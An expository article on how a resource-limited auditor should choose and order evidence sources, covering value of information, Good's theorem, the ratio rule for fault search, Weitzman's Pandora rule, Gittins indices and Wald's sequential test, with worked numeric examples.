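# How bounded agents should allocate limited inspection effort among sources of evidence

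## What it means to allocate inspection effort

Allocating inspection effort means deciding which pieces of evidence to examine, and in what order, when examining all of them would take too much time or money. An accountant auditing a company checks a sample of its invoices. A firm checking whether software behaved properly during testing reads only some of the logs. In each case someone has to make a decision, and the evidence matters only because it might improve that decision.

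The basic theory dates from the mid-twentieth century and belongs to statistics and decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. It mostly describes an agent that uses up resources to gather each piece of evidence but plans the whole inspection perfectly and understands whatever it reads at once, with no effort. No real agent can do this. A *bounded agent* is one for which inspecting, planning or interpreting uses up scarce time or computation, and how much of the classical theory still applies to it depends on which of these activities do so.

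### The formal problem

The auditor is the party that inspects, and the auditee is the party whose behaviour it inspects; they may be the same agent. The auditor starts with a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. It must eventually make a final decision, such as whether to release a system or hold it back, and it knows how much it would lose from each decision in each state. Before deciding, it can open sources of evidence, such as logs, tests, documents and the auditee's own account of itself. Opening a source takes effort, and the auditor knows beforehand how likely each finding would be if the auditee were guilty and if it were innocent. It needs a rule for choosing, after any sequence of findings, whether to stop or which source to open next.

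Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, gives a general statement of problems like this one. Tuisov's subject is computer programs that spend computation before returning an answer, but a computation in the model is just a costly observation that matters only through the final decision, and opening a file fits that description. Write h for everything the auditor has found so far, and R(h) for its expected loss if it stops now and decides as well as it can. The lowest expected total of losses and costs that it can reach from h, V(h), satisfies

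V(h) = min { R(h), min over unopened sources s of [ cost(s) + E V(h + finding from s) ] }

where E is the average over what the source might turn out to contain. The auditor compares deciding now with opening each source and then carrying on as well as possible. It stops when no source brings the total below R(h). The model leaves out any case where opening a source changes the world, so an auditee that behaves better because it expects a visit falls outside it.

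For example, an auditor must release or hold a system that may have misbehaved, and it gives misconduct a probability of 0.2. Releasing a guilty system loses 100, holding an innocent one loses 30, and the right decision loses nothing. If the auditor inspects nothing, releasing loses 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average and holding loses 0.8 × 30 = 24, so it releases. It would be indifferent if the probability of misconduct were 3/13, or about 0.23, which is only slightly higher than its initial 0.2.

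Three sources are available. Log A takes 10 units of effort to open and shows signs of misconduct in 90% of guilty cases and 10% of innocent ones. Self-report B takes 1 unit and contains a confession in 30% of guilty cases and no innocent ones. Summary C, a digest of the system's activity, takes 3 units and contains something alarming in 60% of guilty cases and 40% of innocent ones.

### What a source is worth

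The value of information is the expected improvement in the final decision from seeing a source, before subtracting its cost. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gives the standard definition. The value of each possible finding is how much better the auditor does by choosing after seeing it than by keeping its original choice, so a finding that leaves the choice unchanged has a value of zero. The value of the source is the average over its possible findings, weighted by their probabilities.

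Take log A. The auditor meets an alarm with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If it released anyway, those cases would contribute 0.18 × 100 = 18 to its expected loss. Holding contributes only 0.08 × 30 = 2.4. So it holds, and saves 15.6. A clean log lowers the probability of misconduct to about 0.03, which may be reassuring, but the auditor was going to release anyway and saves nothing. The whole value of the log, 15.6, comes from the alarms. The same sum gives the other two sources:

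| Source | Expected loss from releasing after an alarm | Expected loss from holding after an alarm | Value of information | Cost | Net value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log A | 18 | 2.4 | 15.6 | 10 | 5.6 | 1.56 |
| Self-report B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Summary C | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

Net value is the value of information minus the cost of inspection. Summary C has negative net value because its evidence is worth less than the three units needed to inspect it.

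An auditor that learned the truth would lose nothing, so perfect information is worth 20 here. Raiffa and Schlaifer use this figure as a ceiling, because no programme of inspection that costs more is worthwhile. The ceiling drops as evidence comes in. An auditor committed to opening log A still expects to lose 4.4 afterwards, so it should never plan to spend more than 4.4 on further inspection.

How much a source reduces uncertainty is a poor measure of its value, because it ignores what the agent stands to gain or lose. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), explains that communication theory's measure of information depends only on probabilities, so financial ruin and a trivial event count as equally informative if they are equally probable. Howard gives the example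 of a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost of doing the work (anywhere from 0 to 1) or the lowest rival bid (anywhere from 0 to 2). Without further information, its best bid brings an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add 1/96 to that, and learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then decide whether to win the contract.

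Tuisov proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the auditor must report on two unrelated facts. One is a coin-flip, and getting it wrong loses 0.02, while the other is true with probability 0.1, and getting it wrong loses 1. A source that settles the coin-flip supplies a full bit of information and is worth 0.01, while a source that settles the other fact supplies less than half a bit and is worth 0.1. Shrinking the loss on the coin-flip increases the ratio between these two values without limit. Information can also be worth nothing. If Summary C's false-alarm rate were 50% instead of 40%, an alarm would still be evidence of guilt, but the summary would be worthless because holding and releasing would then lose the same amount.

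The amount of information a source carries sets an upper limit on its value. Tuisov shows that the value cannot exceed the largest possible loss times √(I/2), where I is the information the source carries about the facts that determine the loss, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Summary C carries about 0.013 nats, so it could not be worth more than 8, whatever the details of the decision. Its actual value is 2.4.

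All of these numbers put costs and losses on one scale and rest on the assumption that an expected loss of 10 is no worse than a certain loss of 10. If an auditor dislikes risk, ranking sources by how much they raise its expected utility can give a different order from ranking them by the most it should pay for each. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the rise in expected utility where attitudes to risk matter. The example assumes a risk-neutral auditor, so this issue doesn't arise.

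### Why free evidence never hurts on average

None of the values in the table is negative, and there is a general reason for this. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct relative to the evidence it uses. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

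Good's proof is short. Let u(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s (minus the loss, in the example), let e be a possible finding, and define

f(a, e) = Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) u(a, s).

This is the contribution that act a makes to expected utility through the cases where the auditor finds e. An auditor that decides without looking must choose one act for all findings, so the best it can get is maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e). An auditor that looks first can choose a different act for each finding, and gets Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e). Now let a* be the best act for the auditor that does not look. For every e, the best act given e does at least as well as a*, so maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ f(a*, e). Adding up over the findings gives

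Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e).

The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the auditor finds. Tuisov makes the same argument by noting that after looking, you can always ignore what you saw and do what you would have done without looking.

The theorem guarantees only that looking does not make the auditor worse off on average, so it can still lead to a loss in a particular case. With probability 0.08, the system is innocent and log A contains a false alarm. The auditor then holds a system that it would have released without looking, and loses 30.

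It also needs several assumptions, some of which are easy to miss:

- Looking costs nothing.
- The auditor updates correctly, by replacing P(s) with P(s | e), and knows in advance that it will do so.
- Having looked, it chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
- Every act that was open to it before is still open, including the one it would have chosen without looking. It is free to ignore the evidence.
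- Looking does not affect the facts that decide how well each act turns out.
- Working out what the evidence means costs nothing either.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed slightly. Graves (1989, online 2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to an agent whose evidence is itself uncertain, as when the auditor can only partly read a smudged entry. Others cannot, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion plainly false as a claim about informed decisions in general. For a bounded auditor, the assumption that needs most attention is that processing evidence takes no time or effort. The inequality has no separate term for this work, but taking the "max" requires the auditor to calculate P(s | e) and then find the best act.

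Good came close to this point. Ayer's puzzle was about evidence that a person already possesses, and a theorem about gathering new evidence does not obviously answer it. As Torsell explains, Good replied that existing evidence can be thought of as a record, and that consulting the record is an observation like any other, worth making so long as it uses negligible resources. An auditor with ten thousand unread logs on its own disk already has the evidence in one sense, but the theorem justifies reading the logs only if doing so uses almost no resources.

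### A price or a budget

Once inspection does cost something, it matters a good deal what form the cost takes. The auditor may face a price, so that each unit spent on inspection counts against it just as a unit of loss does. Or it may have a hard budget, which it can spend freely until the money or time runs out. Tuisov treats these as separate objectives, along with a third for an agent that must keep going until it has proof. (The last would be no use in the example. Only a confession proves anything, and nothing can prove innocence.)

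The best source depends on whether we rank by net value or by value per unit of effort. Log A ranks first by net value, with 5.6 against 5 for the self-report, but the self-report ranks first by value per unit of effort, with 6 against 1.56. A source worth opening on its own by one measure is also worth opening by the other, since net value is positive exactly when value per unit of effort is above 1.

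Net value is the right measure for an auditor that pays for inspection and will open at most one source. Even then, a small rise in the price of the auditor's time would erase log A's lead. If each unit of inspection cost λ instead of 1, log A would have a net value of 15.6 − 10λ and the self-report 6 − λ. The self-report would move ahead once λ passed about 1.07, a rise of about 7%.

By the same algebra, a source's value per unit of cost is the highest λ at which it is still worth opening, which is 1.56 for log A and 6 for the self-report. This ratio is useful when a tight budget must cover many separate decisions. Suppose the auditor is responsible for a hundred systems like this one and can spend 100 in total. Opening log A for ten of them reduces the expected loss by 156, while reading all hundred self-reports reduces it by 600.

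With a single system and a budget of 10, however, choosing by the ratio works badly. The auditor reads the self-report first and has 9 left, which is too little to read the log. The self-report leaves the expected loss at 14, while reading the log instead would have reduced it to 4.4. The ratio fails here because the auditor must read a source whole or not at all. Tuisov therefore classes value per unit of effort as a heuristic that needs extra assumptions about divisible resources or some relaxation of the budget.

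Choosing by net value is not optimal in general either, because both measures value each source as if the auditor would open it and then stop. Decision theorists call this a *myopic rule*. Starting with a source that takes little effort to inspect will sometimes settle the matter and spare the auditor a more demanding one, but neither measure accounts for that saving. For an exact answer, the auditor has to go back to the equation for V(h), which covers everything that might happen next.

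### Three ways to be bounded

So far, the auditor's only limit has been that it can open just a few of many sources. It chooses them perfectly and draws every correct conclusion from what it reads. We call this limited inspection. Most classical work studies this setting, and the equation for V(h) is a complete answer for such an auditor.

An auditor can also have limited planning, when working out the best order of inspection takes too much computation. Such an auditor might have plenty of money for opening sources but no good way of choosing among them. An adaptive plan specifies what to open first and what to do after each possible finding. If each source either raises an alarm or does not, there are 244 such plans for three sources, 238,145 for four, and about 280 billion for five. The equation for V(h) lets the auditor avoid listing them all, but Tuisov describes solving such equations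 as generally no easier than the original problem.

An auditor's understanding can also be limited, so that it opens the right source but lacks the resources to work out what it means. *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) models a decision-maker that chooses an algorithm and loses utility for the computation it uses. In one example, it must guess a number between 1 and 100 and receives 100 if it is right. An informant offers to reveal the number if the decision-maker first factors the product of two large primes. The offer is worth 99 to an agent that loses no utility by computing, because a blind guess is already worth 1 on average, but it is worth little or nothing to an agent that loses a lot of utility by factoring.

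Audit evidence is often long and technical, and the figures for log A are for a competent reader. Suppose the auditor recognises only half of the signs of misconduct in the log but has the same false-alarm rate. The detection rate then falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the value of the log falls from 15.6 to 6.6. Opening the log still takes effort worth 10, so this auditor should skip it.

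## Which source to inspect first when sources are independent

Solving the equation for V(h) always identifies the best source to open first, but it can take a great deal of computation. In two kinds of problem, the auditor can avoid this work by calculating one number for each source, using only facts about that source, and opening the sources from the highest number down. This number is called an *index*.

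In one of these problems, something has gone wrong and exactly one source contains the cause. In the other, several sources might each contain something useful, but the auditor can use only the best thing it finds.

### Finding a single fault

Suppose somebody has leaked a password, and the auditor knows that the evidence of how it happened is in one of three places. The auditor will keep inspecting them until it finds that evidence.

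| Source | Probability of holding the fault | Cost | Probability per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server log | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Change history | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Configuration file | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

An auditor that follows the order given by the last column opens the configuration file first and the server log last. It spends 1 on the first inspection, another 3 with probability 0.8 and another 10 with probability 0.5, so its expected effort is 1 + 2.4 + 5 = 8.4. If it inspects the sources in order of probability instead, it starts with the server log, where the fault is most likely to be, and its expected effort is 10 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 11.7.

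To prove that the second order is the best one, we can swap neighbours. Take any order in which source i comes immediately before source j, and let Q be the probability that the auditor gets as far as i without finding the fault. The pair then adds

Q cᵢ + (Q − pᵢ) cⱼ

to the expected cost, where p is a source's probability of holding the fault and c is its cost. With the two swapped, the pair adds Q cⱼ + (Q − pⱼ) cᵢ. The other sources contribute the same amount either way, because the auditor reaches the later ones only if both i and j fail. So the swap saves pⱼcᵢ − pᵢcⱼ, which is positive exactly when pⱼ/cⱼ is greater than pᵢ/cᵢ. Any order that does not descend by p/c has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair makes it cheaper. In the example, moving the server log behind the change history saves 1.5, moving it behind the configuration file saves another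 1.5, and swapping the remaining two saves 0.3. That accounts for the whole drop from 11.7 to 8.4.

Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, traces the rule to an exercise in a 1957 book by Richard Bellman and notes that it is equivalent to Smith's 1956 rule for scheduling jobs. The expected cost is Σ pᵢTᵢ, where Tᵢ is the total the auditor has spent by the time it has opened source i. A workshop minimises the same sum when it minimises the waiting time of its jobs, weighted by their importance, with p as the importance of a job and c as its length.

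These three sources are not strictly independent, because if the auditor does not find the fault in the configuration file, the other two become more likely to contain it. But both probabilities rise by the same factor, so the inspection order does not change. The rule also holds if each source has its own independent chance of containing a fault and the auditor needs to find only one.

The rule assumes that the auditor must open the source that holds the fault, even after ruling out all the others. If the auditor only has to name that source, the rule can pick the wrong one to open first. Suppose there are only two sources. Source A has a 0.9 probability of holding the fault and takes 10 units of effort to inspect, while source B has a 0.1 probability and takes 2 units. The ratios of probability to effort are 0.09 and 0.05, so the rule would have the auditor open A first. But opening B would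 identify the faulty source with only 2 units of effort, whether or not the fault is in B.

### When the auditor can overlook the fault

A tired or hurried reader can open the right file and miss the important line. Let q be the probability that the auditor notices the fault when it inspects the source that holds it. If each look has the same fresh chance of success, the value of the m-th look at a source depends on the ratio

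p (1 − q)^(m−1) q / c.

The numerator is the probability that the fault is there, and that the auditor missed it on every previous look and finds it on this one. The best plan is to look in descending order of this ratio. With perfect detection, the ratio becomes p/c again. Lidbetter credits the result to David Blackwell, whose solution appeared in a 1964 paper by Matula, and to Black, who found it independently in 1965.

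Black proved this with a graph of the probability of having found the fault against the time spent so far. Each look adds a sloping step whose width is the time it takes and whose height is the probability of finding the fault on that look. The expected search time is an area above these steps. Every plan worth considering eventually makes the same looks and so has the same steps, and the area is smallest when the steepest steps come first. The auditor can always follow this order because each failed look at a source makes the next step for that source flatter, so a second look never comes before the first.

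The rule is equivalent to always making the look with the highest chance of finding the fault per unit of effort, given everything that has failed so far. This is myopic, but here it is exactly optimal. In Lidbetter's simplest case, two boxes are equally likely to hold the target and equally quick to search, and a look in the right box finds the target half the time. After one failure, the target is in the searched box with probability 1/3 and in the other with probability 2/3, so the searcher switches. If the second look also fails, the probabilities return to one half each.

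In the password case, suppose the auditor finds configuration files hard to read and notices a fault in them only 40% of the time, but always notices one in the other two sources. The ratio for the configuration file falls from 0.2 to 0.08, so the change history, at 0.1, now comes before it. A second reading of the configuration file has a ratio of only 0.048, so the server log comes before that reading, even though the log takes ten times as much effort to inspect.

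A bounded auditor can conveniently allow for its own poor reading by multiplying the probability that each source contains the evidence by its chance of understanding that evidence. But this assumes that every look has a fresh chance of success, which is often false for such an auditor. Someone who misses a line because they were distracted may catch it the second time, but someone who doesn't know what it means will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, a second look is worth nothing, and the formula overvalues it.

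### Finding and repairing faults in machines

Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1995), in *Decision theoretic troubleshooting*, applied the ratio rule to broken devices. The troubleshooter inspects components one at a time and repairs the faulty one when it finds it, so each component has a cost of inspection and a cost of repair. Breese and Heckerman (1996, online 2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, restate the argument. If exactly one component is at fault, the expected cost is

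Σᵢ [ (1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ₋₁) × inspection costᵢ + pᵢ × repair costᵢ ].

The total repair cost is the same in every order, because the troubleshooter repairs only the faulty component. The best plan is therefore again to inspect components in order of their probability of being faulty per unit of inspection cost, highest first. Some components cannot be inspected. A printer driver file, for example, is very hard to check for corruption but easy to reinstall. The troubleshooter can treat the cost of replacing such a component as its inspection cost and set its repair cost to zero.

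Many useful observations do not inspect any component directly. A driver whose car won't start may try the headlights to see whether the electrical system is working. Breese and Heckerman evaluate such an observation by supposing that the troubleshooter makes it first and then follows the ratio rule, using what it has learned. In the password case, suppose a check that takes 1 unit of effort shows whether the fault is in the server log. Half the time it is, and reading the log takes 10 units. Otherwise the fault is in the configuration file with probability 0.4 or the change history with probability 0.6. The auditor reads the configuration file first and the change history only if necessary, which takes 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8 units on average. The expected total is 1 + 5 + 1.4 = 7.4, compared with 8.4 without the check, so the check is worth making. This method evaluates one extra observation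 at a time, so it can miss a pair that is worth making only together.

The rule requires that there be only one fault, that each action address only one possible fault, and that costs stay constant. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: Hardness of Approximation* (2013) acknowledges that these conditions are quite restrictive. Audits often break the last one, because several records may share an access cost. Suppose the change history and the configuration file are both in an archive that costs 4 units to open. Adding 4 to the cost of each lowers their ratios to about 0.043 and 0.04, so the server log appears to come first at 0.05. The best plan that starts with the server log has an expected cost of 13.4. Opening the archive, reading both files and leaving the server log until last has an expected cost of only 12.4, because the auditor incurs the access cost once. *The Cost of Troubleshooting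 Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (2012) studies problems of this kind, where the simple ratio theorem no longer applies.

### Choosing the best of several finds

Now suppose a team has time to fix one problem before it releases a product. It can look for problems in three places, each of which may or may not reveal something worth fixing:

| Source | Value of the fix | Probability | Cost | Mean value minus cost | Reservation value |
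|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| User complaints | 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.44 |
| Full code review | 50 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 20 |

Weitzman (1979) solved the general version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. An agent called Pandora faces a number of closed boxes with independent prizes. Each box has a prize of unknown size X and a known opening cost c. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she has found.

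Weitzman gives each box a *reservation value* s, which he calls a reservation price. It is the solution of

c = E[max(X − s, 0)].

Suppose Pandora already has a prize worth s. If she opens the box, she gives up c and gains max(X − s, 0), where X is the value of the prize inside. The reservation value is the s at which her expected gain equals c, so she is indifferent between opening this one box and stopping. If the box holds a prize R with probability p and nothing otherwise, then c = p(R − s), so s = R − c/p. For instance, the reservation value of the code review is 50 − 3/0.1 = 20.

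Pandora's best plan is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop as soon as her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. She should never open a box with a negative reservation value if she can walk away with nothing.

In the example this exactly reverses the order by mean value minus cost. The code review comes first, though it has the lowest mean net of cost and fails nine times out of ten. If it succeeds, the team stops. If it fails, the team runs the stress test, and turns to the complaints only if that fails too. The plan is worth

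(5 − 3) + 0.9 × [ (5 − 1) + 0.5 × (5.4 − 0.5) ] = 7.805.

A team that always chose the source with the highest immediate net value, updating after each inspection, would start with the complaints and get 7.52. The gap between this myopic rule and the best plan is small here, but *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) reports cases where it is arbitrarily large.

The team should start with a long shot because it might turn up something good enough to end the search, which is the only reason to inspect a source now rather than later. The complaints can wait, because even a fix worth 6 would leave the stress test and the code review worth trying. The reservation value ignores bad outcomes for the same reason. If the complaints were worth 5 instead of nothing when they failed to reveal the main problem, their mean value would rise by 0.5, but their reservation value would still be 5.44.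 Weitzman concludes that, other things being equal, sources with more widely spread prizes should come earlier.

Inspecting the sources one at a time also has some value. If the team had to commission all three investigations at once, it would pay 4.5 for certain and get 7.43 on average. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, describe a much more extreme case, with very many sources that each have a tiny probability of holding a huge prize. Opening them in turn until one holds a prize works well. For a suitable choice of cost, any scheme that fixes the inspections in advance achieves only a vanishingly small fraction of that benefit, because it either requires far too many inspections or will probably miss the prize.

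### Why the reservation values work

Weitzman's proof is by induction on the number of boxes. He shows, in about a page of algebra, that starting with the box that has the highest reservation value is better than starting with any other. Almost forty years later, Kleinberg and colleagues found a shorter argument (Beyhaghi and Cai, *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, 2023).

Suppose an investor offers to pay the cost of opening a box in return for any excess of the prize's value over s. The average excess is exactly c, so the investor breaks even if Pandora always takes a prize worth more than s. Pandora no longer pays for inspection, and a prize she takes is now worth min(X, s) to her.

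To make this precise, let O be 1 if Pandora opens a certain box and 0 if she doesn't, and let K be 1 if she keeps its prize and 0 otherwise. Her expected gain from the box is

E[K X − O c] = E[K X − O max(X − s, 0)] ≤ E[K X − K max(X − s, 0)] = E[K min(X, s)].

The first step can replace c with the average excess because Pandora decides whether to open the box before she knows X, so O and X are independent. The second step holds because she must open a box to keep its prize, so K is never greater than O. A prize minus its excess over s is min(X, s). Since Pandora keeps at most one prize, her average total gain under any plan is at most the average of the highest min(X, s) among all the boxes, with the highest counted as zero whenever all are negative.

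Weitzman's plan reaches this ceiling. The second step loses something only when Pandora opens a box, finds a prize worth more than s and then takes a different one, which never happens under his plan. A prize above its own box's reservation value is also above those of all the boxes still closed, so Pandora stops searching. She takes that prize because it is larger than her earlier finds; otherwise she would have stopped already. She also ends up with the highest min(X, s). The closed boxes' reservation values are too low for any of them to exceed the capped prize she takes, and if another opened box had a higher capped prize, she would have stopped and taken that prize instead.

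We can check this in the example. When the sources succeed, their capped values are 20 for the code review, 8 for the stress test and 5.44 for the complaints. The average of the highest capped value is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 5.44). Using the unrounded figure for the complaints, this is 7.805, the same as the value of the plan.

### The Gittins index

Both ordering rules are special cases of a result by the statistician John Gittins. As Scully and Terenin present it, an agent has several independent processes and can advance one at a time. Each step brings some reward or cost and may change that process, while the others stay as they are. The problem ends when one process finishes.

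The *Gittins index* of a process doesn't depend on the other processes. It is the fixed payment at which the agent is indifferent between taking the payment now and advancing the process while keeping the option to take the payment later. Under mild technical conditions, a plan is optimal if and only if it always advances a process with the highest index.

Each of Weitzman's boxes is a short process that goes from closed to open to taken. The Gittins index of a closed box is its reservation value, and the index of an open box is the prize inside. Choosing the step with the highest index therefore determines both the order in which to open boxes and when to stop.

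The rule for finding a fault follows from this in two ways. If every box holds either the same prize R or nothing, a box's reservation value is R − c/p, and ranking boxes by reservation value is the same as ranking them by p/c. This covers sources with independent chances of success. For a single fault that can be in only one place, we can use the sum Σ pᵢTᵢ and treat the sources as jobs to schedule, a problem that the Gittins index also solves. The literature on searching for a hidden object also uses Gittins's name for the version in which a search can overlook the object. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) calls the ratios Gittins indices, and *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023) calls the resulting orders Gittins search sequences.

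The general theory is particularly useful when the auditor can inspect a source in stages. Suppose the code review has two parts. A preliminary scan costs 1 and looks promising 40% of the time. A detailed reading costs another 2, and finds the problem worth 50 in a quarter of the promising cases and none of the others. The overall chance of success is still 0.1 and a complete review still costs 3, but the team can now stop after the scan, so the average cost falls to 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 and the index rises from 20 to 50 − 1.8/0.1 = 32. A promising scan raises the index to 42, so the team should continue if the scan is promising and stop if it isn't.

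*Nested Search* (Zhang, 2026) extends this to inspections with a tree structure, like a house-hunter who looks at a neighbourhood, then a street, then a house. Prizes on the same branch can be related, because what the searcher learns along the way is relevant to all of them. An index rule is still optimal, as long as the tree accounts for all the dependence between prizes and the searcher knows its structure in advance.

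### Which audits fit

The ratio rule suits an auditor that knows something went wrong and has to find out where, such as when a missing payment must be in one of several accounts. It is unsuitable when the auditor is unsure whether there is any fault, because it gives no guidance on when to stop searching.

Weitzman's rule suits a choice among alternatives, such as approving one of several suppliers after a separate evaluation of each. It also suits an investigator who needs one violation serious enough to act on. An auditor that has to report every defect is in a different position, because its payoff depends on everything it finds. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, note that Weitzman's solution does not address such cases. (If the defects are independent and their values simply add up, the order doesn't matter at all, and the auditor should open every source with positive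 net value.)

Weitzman's rule in its basic form requires the following:

- What the auditor finds in one source tells it nothing about the others.
- A single look reveals everything relevant in a source.
- The auditor knows the probabilities, the possible prizes and the costs before it starts.
- The cost of a source does not depend on which others the auditor has opened.
- The auditor can go back to an earlier find, and cares only about the average result.
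- It can open as many sources as it likes.
- It cannot choose an alternative without opening it first. Index rules are no longer optimal in general without this condition, as Doval shows in *Pandora's box*.

Weitzman's order can be wrong when the number of inspections is limited. If the team in the example could inspect only one source, it should read the complaints, which come last in that order. If it could inspect two, it should run the stress test first, then do the code review if the test succeeds or read the complaints if it fails. That plan is worth 6.95, while the best plan that starts with the code review, as Weitzman's order does, is worth 6.41. If the team had to choose its two sources in advance, Weitzman's rule would order them correctly, but the team would need another way to choose them.

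Weitzman acknowledged that many of these assumptions are unrealistic and that the rule generalises badly, but he still thought it could serve as a rough guide to planning. The release-or-hold decision from earlier breaks the first assumption because log A and self-report B are both evidence about the same misconduct. A confession in the self-report makes an alarm in the log more likely, and it may also make the log not worth opening. A number computed from the log alone cannot reflect these effects.

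## How many records to read and when to stop

An auditor often has one large set of similar records, such as ten thousand expense claims or chatbot conversation logs, instead of a few distinct sources. No record is an obviously better place to start, so the auditor mainly has to decide how many to read. That depends on whether the auditor wants to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a system is misbehaving at all, or to estimate how common violations are.

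### Testing one record at a time

Suppose 30% of a system's records look suspicious if it is guilty of misconduct and 10% do if it is innocent. After each record, the auditor can compute the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the findings so far if the system is guilty, divided by their probability if it is innocent. The ratio starts at 1. If the records are independent, each suspicious one multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each ordinary one by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

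The *sequential probability ratio test*, from Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), compares the likelihood ratio with two thresholds. The auditor keeps reading while the ratio is between them, and concludes that the system is guilty if the ratio reaches the upper threshold or innocent if it falls to the lower one. According to a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman, Wald was responding to a problem that Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis had encountered as wartime analysts for the US government.

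The thresholds come from the error rates that the auditor will tolerate. If α is the probability of condemning an innocent system and β is the probability of clearing a guilty one, they are

upper = (1 − β)/α and lower = β/(1 − α).

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the auditor stops at 18 or 0.105. Here is one possible run:

| Record | Finding | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.78 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.60 |
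| 3 | Suspicious | 1.81 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 1.41 |
| 5 | Suspicious | 4.23 |
| 6 | Suspicious | 12.70 |
| 7 | Ordinary | 9.88 |
| 8 | Suspicious | 29.64 |

The ratio passes 18 at the eighth record, so the auditor stops and concludes that the system is guilty. Nine ordinary records in a row would have brought the ratio down to 0.104 and cleared the system.

The upper threshold, A, comes from considering all the runs that end with a ratio of at least A. Each of these runs is at least A times as likely if the system is guilty as if it is innocent. Their total probability, which is the probability of conviction, must therefore also be at least A times as high for a guilty system as for an innocent one, so 1 − β ≥ Aα. Wald chooses A by setting the two sides equal. The ratio usually jumps past a threshold, so the true error rates differ a little from the ones the auditor chose, but the rate of false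 convictions cannot exceed 1/A, which is 5.6% here.

By Wald's approximations, the auditor reads an average of about 15 records if the system is guilty and 17 if it is innocent, though the true averages are slightly higher because of the jumps. An auditor that fixed its sample size in advance would need 33 records for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer records on average in either case.

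The theorem covers only those two possibilities. If the true rate of suspicious records is about 19%, the ratio doesn't tend to rise or fall, and the auditor reads about 24 records on average, though a particular run can go on much longer. The records must also be independent once we know whether the system is guilty, which they aren't if all the suspicious ones came from one bad afternoon.

### Stopping when each record has a price

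An auditor that knows its losses can use them to set the stopping thresholds, instead of relying on conventional error rates such as 5% and 10%. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) analyzes when an agent should stop and act and when it should take another observation. It gives an explicit solution for the case of two actions and a fixed loss per observation.

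The best policy is for the auditor to release the system when the current probability of guilt, p, is below one threshold, hold it when p is above a second, higher threshold, and keep reading when p is between them. This follows from the equation for V(h). Any fixed plan for reading and deciding has one expected total loss if the system is guilty and another if it is innocent, so its overall expected loss is a straight line in p. The lowest achievable loss, V(p), is the lowest of these lines at each value of p, so its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its own points. Releasing the system immediately is one of the plans, so if it is optimal at two values of p, it is also optimal everywhere between them. The same is true of holding the system immediately. The odds of guilt are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so this is Wald's test again, with thresholds that depend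 on the prior and the losses.

Finding the exact thresholds takes more work, and a myopic rule tends to stop too early. The auditor in the earlier example gives misconduct a probability of 0.2, loses 100 by releasing a guilty system and loses 30 by holding an innocent one. If reading each record counts as a loss of 0.25, the auditor should start, because reading one record reduces the expected loss from its decision by 3.6. After four ordinary records in a row, the probability of guilt falls to 0.084. One suspicious record would then raise it only to 0.215, below the 0.231 at which the auditor would hold the system. A myopic auditor therefore sees no value in another record and releases the system.

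But two suspicious records would raise the probability to 0.45. If the auditor reads one more record, and a second only if the first is suspicious, it pays 0.28 on average and reduces its expected loss by 0.48. In *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973), the statistician Herman Chernoff remarks that myopic rules often seem to give satisfactory results, but people seldom compare them with optimal ones. He suggests looking two steps ahead, or asking whether any number of further readings would be better than stopping now.

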